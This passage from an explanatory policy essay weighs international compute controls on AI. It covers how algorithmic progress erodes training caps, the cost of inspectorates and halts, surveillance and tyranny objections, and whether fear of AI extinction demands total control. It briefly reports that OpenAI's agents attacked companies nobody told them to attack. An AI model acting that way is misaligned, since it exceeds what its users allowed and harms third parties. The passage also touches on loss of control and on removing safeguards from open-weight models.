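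He thinks even this would be better than the present course, because people would have had several extra years to study the problem and criticise the companies' arguments. But his greatest concern about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He says anyone who is very afraid of that should prefer a complete shutdown.

### How quickly the limits go out of date

An agreement can also fail without anyone breaking it, because a fixed compute limit permits more capable models as algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes each improvement as a shift in the curve that relates training compute to capability. If training becomes ten times more efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces the kind of model that used to take 10^25.

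To measure how fast the required compute falls, researchers look for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses these comparisons to check its statistical estimates. Estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three in which the required compute halves every six to eight months, or falls about three- to fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the model that has reached each level with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute needed halves every two months.

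The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit. If algorithms become r times more efficient each year, a run at the limit will match those models after

log(100) / log(r) years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^24 FLOP matches a 10^26 model |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

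If today's best models took 10^27 FLOP to train, it would become possible to match them within the limit in a little over six years at the threefold rate. In any of these cases, a fixed limit would allow models as capable as today's best long before a decades-long halt ended.

The fastest rate probably overstates how quickly algorithms would improve under a halt. It describes developers who are catching up and can copy published techniques and train on the answers of stronger models. During a halt, nobody would legally be making stronger models to copy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured gain from 2017 to 2023 came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help large training runs more than small ones. If compute stopped growing, much of the apparent progress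 in algorithms might therefore stop too, and a secret project with few chips would benefit less from what remained.

MIRI would slow progress further by banning the research itself. For a run of 10^24 FLOP to stay below today's frontier for thirty years, efficiency could grow by no more than

100^(1/30) ≈ 1.17 times a year.

That is 17% a year, compared with 200% at the threefold rate. The ban could therefore work despite some leaks, but it would have to stop most of the progress.

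MIRI's proposal would forbid citizens of member countries to fund, teach, publish or assist banned research anywhere in the world, including in countries outside the coalition. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it could face arrest. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to take up safer work, which would make it more expensive for a rogue state to hire them.

Barnett lists several ways a research ban could fail. Researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government might keep inspectors out of its secret laboratories, and others would then suspect it of cheating whether or not it was. Most seriously, AI might do the research, and watching a few thousand scientists would achieve little if anyone with a good enough model and a few chips could use it to look for better algorithms. Once AI can do most of the thinking as well as most of the coding at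 the leading companies, a ban would have to cover what people ask their computers to do.

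## What would the regime cost in staff, money and freedom?

A government would need far more staff to monitor what people ask AI to do than to monitor only large training runs. The cost of either depends on how many chips, buildings and owners inspectors must cover.

### Chips, buildings and owners

By January 2026, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so by the end of 2026 the total should be roughly

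15 million × 2.5 ≈ 37 million H100-equivalents.

The number of physical chips is smaller than the H100-equivalent total because newer chips are faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined power of 2 million H100s. If the average chip in use equals two H100s, about 18 million chips are in use.

Much of this hardware is in a few places. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres, which together can draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites then on its list held 44% of the world's AI compute. Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

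About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. A deal between the two would cover about four-fifths of that compute. Chinese inspectors would have far more to inspect than American inspectors would. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest American site.

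The rest is harder to count. Another Epoch database lists over 500 clusters, and universities, hospitals and ordinary companies probably have thousands more that exceed MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s.

### How many inspectors?

Existing inspectorates are small. The table gives round figures for the mid-2020s, and the last column shows how many people inspecting 500 data centres would take at the same staffing rate.

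| Agency | Staff | Yearly budget | What it oversees | Staff for 500 data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW (chemical weapons) | 500 | €80 million | About 5,000 industrial plants | 50 |
| IAEA safeguards department | 900 | €160 million | About 1,300 nuclear sites | 350 |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,800 | $950 million | 94 power reactors, plus other users of nuclear material | 15,000 |
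| DEA's programme for legal drugs | 2,000 | $600 million | About 2 million registered companies and people | Fewer than 1 |
| FDA | 18,000 | $7 billion | Medicines, medical devices, most food | No useful comparison |

The estimates differ so much mainly because some agencies watch more closely than others. The IAEA can visit most sites only occasionally, but a large data centre could exceed MIRI's training limit within hours, so somebody or something would have to watch it constantly. Acheson's advisers expected to need 300 inspectors to guard one enrichment plant. At that rate, 500 data centres would need 150,000 inspectors.

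The next table shows a low and a high case. The numbers of sites and inspectors, the salaries and the price of the devices are all assumptions. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| What the regime covers | Large sites only, as under Aguirre's cap | Every cluster above sixteen H100s, as under MIRI's agreement |
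| Monitored sites | 500 | 3,000, after owners move small clusters into bigger buildings |
| Inspectors on duty at each site | 2 (one American, one Chinese) | 4 |
| Inspectors employed | 500 × 2 × 5 = 5,000 | 3,000 × 4 × 5 = 60,000 |
| Analysts, investigators and office staff | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| Cost of staff at $250,000 each | $1.9 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Monitoring devices for 18 million chips, replaced every four years | $0.2 billion, at $50 a chip | $2.3 billion, at $500 a chip |
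| Total per year | $2.1 billion | $25 billion |

Even the low case is about ten times the American export-control bureau's 2023 budget of $200 million. *The Geopolitical Chessboard* recounts that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, complained that this budget was "like the cost of a few fighter jets".

The industry could easily pay for the regime. A fee covering all its costs would be about $4 million a year per site in the low case and about $8 million in the high case. By comparison, a single data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion to build, according to Epoch AI. Amazon could afford the fee, but a university with twenty chips couldn't, so small owners would probably give up their hardware and rent from large companies. That would make computing more concentrated.

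Recruiting the staff may be harder than raising the money. The high case needs 90,000 people, a hundred times as many as the IAEA's safeguards department, and many of them would have to understand AI hardware well enough to catch an expert cheating. AI companies want to hire the same people. If a sensor like the one Kimpson tested worked reliably on whole data centres, a few hundred inspectors might be enough for the low case, so governments would get more from early spending on devices than on recruitment.

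### What each policy would cost the economy

Inspectors would account for little of a strict regime's cost. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of American GDP, up from 0.7% before the boom. That is about $430 billion a year in a $31 trillion economy. Worldwide, companies probably bought AI chips equal to 22 million H100s during 2026. At an assumed $15,000 per H100-equivalent, they cost about $330 billion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that this excludes much of the cost of servers, networks and buildings.

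**Chip registration**, with a staff of 1,000 and a worldwide network for checking chips' locations, would cost about $260 million a year, or 0.06% of American AI investment. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, guesses that the full set of chip rules in Plan A, including inspections, would raise chip prices by "a few percent". The price of a given amount of computing power falls about 30% a year, so a 3% increase would cancel roughly one month's decline. Users would lose almost nothing directly. The main commercial risk is that foreign customers distrust the tracking and buy elsewhere.

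A capability ceiling would hurt the leading labs most. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* predicts that slower progress and compulsory publication of research would "dramatically cut AI company profits" in the short run, but that the companies would do better in the longer run, because otherwise everyone would probably be dead. Other users of chips would suffer less. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total.

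A ceiling would delay any benefits of superintelligence. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with the deal and would have arrived in 2030 without it. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million more deaths. Nobody knows whether it could, and human-expert-level AI, which Plan A would allow in the 2030s, might save many of those people anyway.

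**A halt** like the one Scher and colleagues propose would leave today's models running, so businesses could keep finding new uses for them. But people would lose the benefits of more capable general models for as long as the halt lasted. Prices would also fall much more slowly. Alexander says that AI of a given quality becomes about 40 times cheaper to run each year, and better algorithms, which MIRI would mostly forbid, are a large part of the reason. A halt would also stop researchers from learning by studying stronger models. Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that a pause at GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019, would have left the world far worse off. The planners agree, which is one reason they would keep building more capable AI for several years before pausing.

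Suppose that a ceiling would reduce AI investment by a quarter to a half, and a halt by half to nine-tenths. Suppose also that models better than today's would otherwise add 0.5 to 3 percentage points to annual economic growth, and that a ceiling would eliminate half of that gain and a halt all of it.

| | Registration | Ceiling | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in US AI investment per year | Close to zero | $110–215 billion | $215–390 billion |
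| Extra US output forgone in the tenth year, in today's economy | Close to zero | 2.5–16%, or $0.8–5 trillion | 5–34%, or $1.6–11 trillion |

The first row measures disruption more than loss, because investors would put much of the money elsewhere. The second row is a real loss, but its size depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. Krier doubts the planners' forecast that AI will soon make the economy grow explosively. If the planners are right, the upper figures are far too low, because the economy would double within a few years instead of gaining three points of growth. People who expect the most from AI should therefore also expect a halt to cost the most, and many of them also expect AI to be the most dangerous.

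A sudden halt could also cause a recession. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the St. Louis Fed estimated that AI investment contributed about one percentage point to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. The net effect was smaller, because the United States imports much of the equipment and GDP doesn't count imports. The five big cloud companies were also on course to invest more in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in. If they have borrowed to build data centres for models that nobody is allowed to train, their lenders could lose money too.

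The cost of a halt has been rising quickly. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $15 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 and $131 billion in nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Each year that governments wait, more companies, workers and pension funds have a reason to oppose a halt.

### Could the controls be more dangerous than AI?

Many critics would object even if the regime cost nothing. Adam Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) argued that a system for tracking computers "would open the door to a different type of disaster" in the form of repressive state control of communication, movement and much else. Governments would be accepting a real danger to guard against a hypothetical catastrophe, which the system might not even prevent.

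Thierer argued that inspectors would have to watch every project as it happened, because useful and dangerous robots depend on mostly the same science. Scientists who feared losing trade secrets or annoying an official would then drop some good projects, including some that would have made the world safer. Thierer also asked who would pay for such a system, who would run it, and how it could reach every place where someone might do risky work.

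Thierer was mainly answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had discussed mass surveillance as a defence against technologies that let a few people destroy civilisation. A regime that counts chips is much less intrusive, because it mostly involves monitoring buildings. Who would pay also looks like a less serious problem when even the high estimate is about 6% of American AI investment. But the point about research applies directly to MIRI's agreement, under which officials would have to interview scientists and decide which ideas they may pursue.

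"Hypothetical" also described the danger from AI better in 2023 than it does now, because OpenAI's agents have since attacked companies that nobody told them to attack. An AI that disempowers humanity and a global tyranny built on chip controls are both still hypothetical, though some smaller real events support each forecast. Thierer's comparison of a real danger with a hypothetical one is therefore too simple.

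David Schneider-Joseph, a specialist in AI computing who advised the federal government on chip export controls, compares the two forecasts more directly. Writing as thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, he objects to a common argument for slowing down. It holds that the world can either accept a large risk of extinction or remove most of the risk at the price of a short delay. Schneider-Joseph replies that this depends on how governments enforce the delay:

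1. To control the world's compute, a regime would need severe powers, and compute would be one of the most valuable resources on Earth.
2. Whoever ran the regime would therefore have enormous power.
3. They could use it to keep themselves in office permanently, especially at a time when many democracies are getting weaker.
4. A permanent tyranny could involve so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction.

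Schneider-Joseph thinks this risk is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent. He doesn't calculate either risk, and the third step of his argument is the weakest. Governments already control nuclear weapons and armies, and most have not become permanent tyrannies. But a ruler who relies on an army needs many soldiers to cooperate, and they can refuse orders. If AI eventually does most of the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler who controls the computers might need hardly anyone's cooperation. His fear is therefore more reasonable than a comparison with ordinary regulators suggests.

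Schneider-Joseph also rejects the comparison with uranium. An inspector can make sure that uranium goes only into power stations without knowing anything about who uses the electricity. Chips have so many uses that, in his view, strict control of them must intrude on everyone who uses them. He spent months looking for a technical way to detect the dangerous uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

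Ammann and Dalrymple are more hopeful in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. They think special hardware, which engineers would still have to develop, could let a developer prove that a model had passed certain safety tests, or let a data centre prove that nobody had altered its workload, without revealing anything sensitive. Kimpson's sensor distinguished training from inference without reading any data, which also suggests that Schneider-Joseph is too pessimistic about limits on training. But a sensor like that can't distinguish a request for a recipe from one for a better training algorithm. Schneider-Joseph's objection is therefore much stronger against a regime that must also control inference, as MIRI's own reasoning may now require.

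He still accepts some export controls and some rules that make sellers check who their customers are. He objects to severe control and thinks the risk of tyranny grows with its severity.

### The extension of powers

A regime could also start with modest powers and gain more. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, calls this "function creep". Police may, for example, introduce facial recognition to find missing children and soon use it for mass surveillance. If chips had a remote off-switch, a government could use it to shut down any computing it found inconvenient, or to help a favoured company against its competitors.

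Vipra adds that the controls could fail at their original purpose and still leave these powers in place. Foreign countries that resented the controls would put more money into their own chip industries. Some would eventually make uncontrolled chips, while everyone who had bought controlled ones would still be subject to the switch. The United States might also secretly make uncontrolled chips for itself. Joint inspection of chip factories, as in MIRI's agreement, would partly address the risk of secret production, but Vipra's argument is strong against controls that one country imposes on the rest.

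Krier makes a similar complaint about Plan A. He says that most of the worst crimes in history depended on the machinery of the state, and that the plan would give states new machinery, including network taps and a way to shut down most training. The plan's verification system is good at catching countries that break the deal but does little to stop governments from abusing the equipment. He also argues that moving power from companies to governments doesn't make it less concentrated.

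The planners reply that the American president can already take over a company's production with emergency powers, block its models with export controls, and see what is happening in its data centres. They say taps that foreign governments can also read would make it harder to do these things in secret. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gives their argument some support, but the department withdrew the controls within weeks, which shows the limits of the existing powers. A president with a permanent, lawful way to cut off any data centre would face fewer obstacles.

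### The loss of open-weight models

People who want privacy from companies and governments can run an open-weight model on their own computer. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Plan A would stop companies from training new advanced open models after 2030. Nobody would search people's computers for old models, but those would fall further behind each year.

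One critic of Plan A worries about surveillance because the planners expect most of the economy to depend on AI, which people will use to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. If all of this runs in monitored data centres, a government with access to the monitoring can read nearly everything. The critic asks how people would feel about a law that gave officials access to every file on their computers. The plan includes promises of privacy, but it has no strong means of enforcing them, and a government could drop them while keeping the rest of the plan.

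The critic argues that open weights protect more than the few people who run their own models today. A medium-sized company can put a model on its own servers, and customers can buy access from small firms that specialise in privacy. Similarly, when many people use encryption, the police can't treat its use as suspicious, and anyone who later becomes a target can switch to it.

A defender of the plan answered that the government can already access conversations with commercial chatbots. The critic's side replied that investigators normally need a good reason and have to go through the company, whereas a tap would give them direct access. The defender also expected companies to compete on privacy if a capability ceiling kept them from offering smarter models. European governments might insist on trustworthy systems for their own secrets. Ordinary customers could plausibly benefit too, but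 only if those governments shared their protections with the public.

The planners propose open research instead of open weights. They argue that users who want to know whether a model is secretly working against them would learn more from its code and training data than from its weights. Open weights are also easier to misuse, because removing a finished model's safeguards takes much less compute than training a new model from published code. Some readers would rather have the weights for auditing, because many techniques for looking inside a model require them. One of the planners then acknowledged that most of the training data would stay in a closed database that only AI systems could fully check.

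Neither side's argument about auditing settles the privacy question. Publishing an algorithm lets another company build a similar model, but it doesn't let a person run one at home without being watched.

### Alexander's defence

In July 2026, Alexander answered people who had called Plan A a "global panopticon". He argued that the chip rules fall on a few factories, cloud companies and data centres, much as the rules for controlled medicines fall mainly on the businesses that make and sell them, so most people would never meet an inspector. He estimates that chip-making would go from about as annoying as the average American industry to more annoying than 95% of American industries.

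Alexander also points out how much surveillance people already accept. Banks know what their customers buy and report suspicious payments. After a shooter killed eight people in Canada in February, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly discussed whether to tell the police. January's chip-export rules make sellers check even their customers' customers, and he says hardly anyone called them dystopian. But those rules apply only to certain exports to China, so they are a weaker precedent for controls on American data centres than he suggests.

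Alexander's most important argument is that power would be more concentrated without the rules. If the race continues, he expects one company to win most of the profits from AI and its government to take it over or become its partner, leaving ordinary people with little say. Under Plan A, the planners expect about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Alexander says anyone who rejects this plan needs another way to stop power from concentrating.

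This is a good answer to critics who compare the regime with an ideal world of small companies and private computers. It also answers Thierer's fear that controls on AI chips must mean controls on people's movements. But it doesn't fully answer Schneider-Joseph, who worries mainly about what the people at the top could do with the regime. They wouldn't need to inspect anyone's home if they could decide which companies, newspapers and political parties had access to AI.

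Alexander concedes part of this. A government could ban open weights, which concentrates power, and then fail to require the open research that is supposed to spread it out again. One participant in the discussion of Plan A argued more generally that for every plan that shares power, there is a nearly identical one in which the governments keep it, and that the governments will choose between them. One of the planners replied that power shared among several governments, some of them democratic, would still be much better than one dictator. That's true, but the democracies would need a real say, and the United States and China would have little reason to give them one.

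### From data centres to home computers

The rules might also extend beyond data centres. Plan A as written would not require a licence for laptops. But governments might tax consumer hardware, or require it to use chips that can't train AI, if world production roughly doubled from its current level. Alexander expects that to happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates.

Several of his readers found this the most worrying part of the plan. Graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying grids of numbers, so a chip that blocked AI training would either be bad at other tasks or have to monitor its owner's activity. Others replied that the chips in data centres already differ a lot from those in gaming computers, and that regulators could leave a wide margin between the two. However, manufacturers could design chips to fall just within the limit. After Nvidia did this with the export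 limits, Raimondo warned in 2023 that if it did so again, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

One reader, who runs old server hardware at home, could accept the rules only if they never covered anything that an ordinary household outlet can power. An American outlet supplies at most about 1,800 watts, enough for two H100s at 700 watts each. MIRI's limit of sixteen is well above that. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year and regulators lowered the limit to match, it would fall from sixteen to two in

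log(16 / 2) / log(3) ≈ 1.9 years.

A government could promise by law never to set the threshold below the household limit, but it would then have to control research to slow improvements in algorithms. Under a threshold as low as MIRI's, people would probably have to give up some freedom either to own computers or to research algorithms. A cap as high as Aguirre's would preserve both freedoms for much longer, but it would permit far more capable AI.

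## Is anything less than total control inconsistent with the threat?

Losing the freedom to own a powerful computer looks like a small price if the alternative is extinction. Some people conclude that anyone who really believes AI could kill everyone has to accept total control, and that a believer who asks only for audits or a slower pace is contradicting themselves. This is the consistency argument. Written out, it goes:

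1. Without controls, advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone.
2. When a threat is that bad, people should support whichever policy leaves the least risk of it.
3. Total control leaves less risk than any partial measure, such as audits, release licences or a slower pace.
4. So anyone who accepts premise 1 must support total control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is the weakest because it ignores any harm the policy itself does.

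### Who uses the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known demand of this kind in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He wrote in TIME that the pause would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed because the letter was "asking for too little". He expected superhuman AI to kill everyone and thought learning to build it safely could take thirty years or more.

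His own proposals were among the strictest. He wanted to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, without exceptions for governments or militaries, and to shut down all the large clusters. Governments would track every graphics processor sold, including gaming cards, and lower the ceiling on training compute as algorithms improved. He also supported using force to uphold the ban if necessary.

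Scher and colleagues argue from a much lower probability. They note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and call accepting such a risk "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

This comparison shows that a 10% chance of extinction would justify far more than governments are doing now, but not which policy they should choose. A thicker containment building makes a reactor safer without giving anyone power over the rest of the economy. Engineers can also estimate how often a pump fails, whereas the 10% is a matter of opinion. And governments haven't been this careful with every risk, having lived with thousands of nuclear weapons since the 1950s.

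Senator Bernie Sanders has turned the argument against the companies. When he announced his bill in September 2026, he said that if AI leaders admit they are losing control of their technology, it is irresponsible for society to let them make it more advanced (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In a letter to AI companies, his Senate office called their conduct "a betrayal of your own stated commitments" and quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, along with similar promises from Meta and OpenAI.

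That is a charge of breaking a promise, which is easier to prove than a contradiction between someone's beliefs and the policies they support. But all the promises were conditional. Meta, for instance, said it would stop if a model reached a critical level of risk that it couldn't reduce. Sanders would have to show that a company's own condition for stopping was met and that the company carried on anyway.

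Sceptics reject the reasoning that leads to total control because they find total control unacceptable. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm. It says the only way to prevent all misuse of AI models would be to stop people from using them directly, and treats this as a reason to be extremely careful about regulating their development at all. This is a good objection to demanding perfect safety. But according to Yudkowsky, some opponents go further and conclude that the threat can't be real because the remedy would be so awful. That doesn't follow, since what AI will do doesn't depend on whether people like the remedies.

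Others doubt that the people raising the alarm mean it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Dario Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. This is a fair reason not to let Anthropic regulate itself, Karpf's main point, but it is poor evidence about the danger, because people who don't run AI companies have given similar warnings. For example, Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023.

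### If AI is like a nuclear weapon

A different version of the argument came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its contract's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After Anthropic refused, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries.

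Amodei had recently said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson applied that comparison to Anthropic itself. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, Thompson argued, the government would have every reason to destroy the company. He concluded that if AI is that powerful, Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

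The economics writer Noah Smith agreed in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argued that a state can't function without a monopoly on force, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. He also asked why anyone can use an AI agent without a licence, when an angry teenager might soon be able to have one design a deadly virus and order a sample. He suspects this is mainly because nobody has done it yet. By August, the director of the CIA was saying that comparing AI's capabilities to nuclear weapons would "not be misplaced", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

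The nuclear comparison is a good argument that governments won't leave very powerful AI entirely to companies. But it points to state control, which may not mean less AI. A government that took over Anthropic to use its models might build stronger ones even faster, and MIRI's team rated the risk of losing control as high under a national project. Thompson doesn't want to restrict AI to a few trusted parties either. He thinks open models are safer because the best defence against AI will be more AI. Few people would say the same about nuclear weapons, so he doesn't seem to take the comparison literally.

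The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the comparison between AI and the bomb in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He argues that a bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialisation, which also produced terrible weapons. Free societies banned or regulated particular dangerous uses of industry rather than letting the government take over every factory. Patel thinks private companies are the wrong institutions to look after superintelligence, but sees no reason to think the White House would be better. He also expects officials to abuse terms like "catastrophic risk". They could, for example, call a model manipulative because it criticises the president's tariffs.

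Banning harmful uses of AI works well against misuse. It works less well if the danger is the model itself, because a ban on cyberattacks doesn't help once nobody can enforce it against the AI. Patel accepts that regulation could help companies slow down together, but doesn't know how to design it so that a government couldn't exploit it.

The investor Marc Andreessen also saw hypocrisy in the dispute, observing that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who had called for more oversight for years, replied that someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. Wiblin added that Thompson's account may be right about what powerful governments tend to do, but that this doesn't make their behaviour acceptable. The account also doesn't fit the Pentagon's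 behaviour very well, since a government truly worried about private superweapons would have acted against the whole industry.

### A simple test

A better version of premise 2 would count the harm that a policy does as well as the harm it prevents. Total control beats partial measures only if

extra risk removed > danger created + other costs.

Suppose that partial measures leave an 8% chance of an AI catastrophe and total control leaves 2%, so total control removes an extra 6 percentage points. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this test. Suppose also that the main danger of total control is a permanent tyranny, which would be as bad as the catastrophe. If the chance of tyranny is 3%, the total risk is

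2% + 3% = 5%,

and total control wins. If it is 8%, the total is

2% + 8% = 10%,

and partial measures win. Someone who puts the danger of tyranny at 8% and prefers partial measures can believe in the AI threat just as firmly as someone who puts it at 3% and wants total control.

Only the risk of tyranny that the regime adds should count against it. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarians, but they think the present race creates more. If the race had a 5% chance of ending in tyranny and the regime raised that to 8%, the regime would add only 3 percentage points, and total control would still be the better choice.

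The comparison also depends on how bad the tyranny would be. If it were twice as bad as extinction, as some critics of compute controls fear it could be, a 3% chance of it would count as 6%, and the two options would be equally bad. If it were half as bad, an 8% chance would count as 4%, and total control would be the better choice. The calculation should also include lost medical and economic benefits. If people would accept 2 points of extra risk to keep those benefits, the danger from the regime would have to be below 4% for total control to be the better choice.

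The result depends heavily on how dangerous AI is without any controls. Suppose that risk is 10%, so that partial measures, which leave 8%, remove a fifth of it, and total control, which leaves 2%, removes four-fifths. If those fractions stay the same at other levels of risk, the extra risk that total control removes is always 60% of the original risk.

| Risk without controls | Extra risk removed by total control | If the regime adds a 3% danger | If the regime adds an 8% danger |
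|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | Tie | Partial measures win |
| 10% | 6 points | Total control wins | Partial measures win |
| 20% | 12 points | Total control wins | Total control wins |
| 95% | 57 points | Total control wins | Total control wins |

So the consistency argument is very strong for Yudkowsky, who expects a catastrophe unless the world stops, and much weaker for someone who puts the risk at 10%. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, yet he opposes a halt. To be consistent in this example, he would have to think that the dangers and drawbacks of total control are at least as bad as an extra 6 to 15 percentage points of catastrophe risk, or that partial measures work much better than the table assumes.

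Amodei appears to believe both. He argues that AI will have enormous benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that it can be built safely. He says that if Anthropic stopped believing the last point, "we would stop". His position is consistent, but it depends on a claim about safety that many of his critics reject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably need an international deal.

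### When one project is enough

The usual defence of partial measures is that threats come in degrees. This is clearly true of misuse. If safeguards stop half of the people who try to use AI for cyberattacks, there will be fewer successful attacks. It is less clearly true of loss of control, where one failure could be irreversible.

Imagine that ten projects would each build a superintelligence, and that a partial measure stops nine of them. If each project has the same independent chance p of killing everyone, the risk from n projects is

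1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that each project is fatal | Risk from ten projects | Risk from one project |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stopping nine of the projects removes most of the risk if each is fairly safe, but only delays the catastrophe if any superintelligence would be fatal. Partial measures would probably reduce the risk somewhat less than the middle rows suggest, because the projects use similar methods and would tend to fail for the same reasons.

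Yudkowsky's view is close to the bottom row. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not reduce deaths by 5%. He also told people proposing a national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence in another country could kill Americans just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules.

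On this view, the value of a partial measure depends on how much time it gains and what people do with that time. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

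At that rate, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months after every new model. If Yudkowsky is right that the safety problem could take thirty years to solve, 126 days is about 1% of the time needed. Someone who thinks researchers need only two more years should care a great deal about 126 days, which is about a sixth of that time. The disagreement over partial measures is therefore largely about how close researchers are to solving the problem.

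Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but changed that to 85 after hearing about the 14 days. He says the driver needs to stop either way. The comparison is fair if the fog is that thick, but slowing down helps a driver who can see far enough ahead to brake. Supporters of pacing therefore need tests that can detect danger before a model becomes uncontrollable, and nobody has shown that such tests exist.

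The same reasoning counts against total control, because a regime that misses one project would also fail if one is enough. The consistency argument tends to compare partial measures as they would work in practice with total control as it would work on paper. The AI Futures Project thinks there is about a 50% chance that its own proposed deal would collapse or become much weaker by 2040. Suppose that total control had the same chance of breaking down and leaving only partial measures. The remaining risk in the earlier example would then be

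0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 8% = 5%.

Total control would reduce the risk by only 3 percentage points, so even a 3% risk of tyranny would cancel the benefit. For someone who is sure that any superintelligence would be fatal, total control may also only delay catastrophe, though probably for much longer than partial control would.

### Waiting and preparing

People who aren't sure the threat is real have another reason to hesitate. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of licensing, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient.

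Uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the consistency argument, because the estimates can already include it. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence is extremely dangerous, in which case partial measures leave an 80% risk and total control leaves 20%. Otherwise there is no risk of catastrophe. The average risks are

0.1 × 80% = 8% and 0.1 × 20% = 2%,

the same as before.

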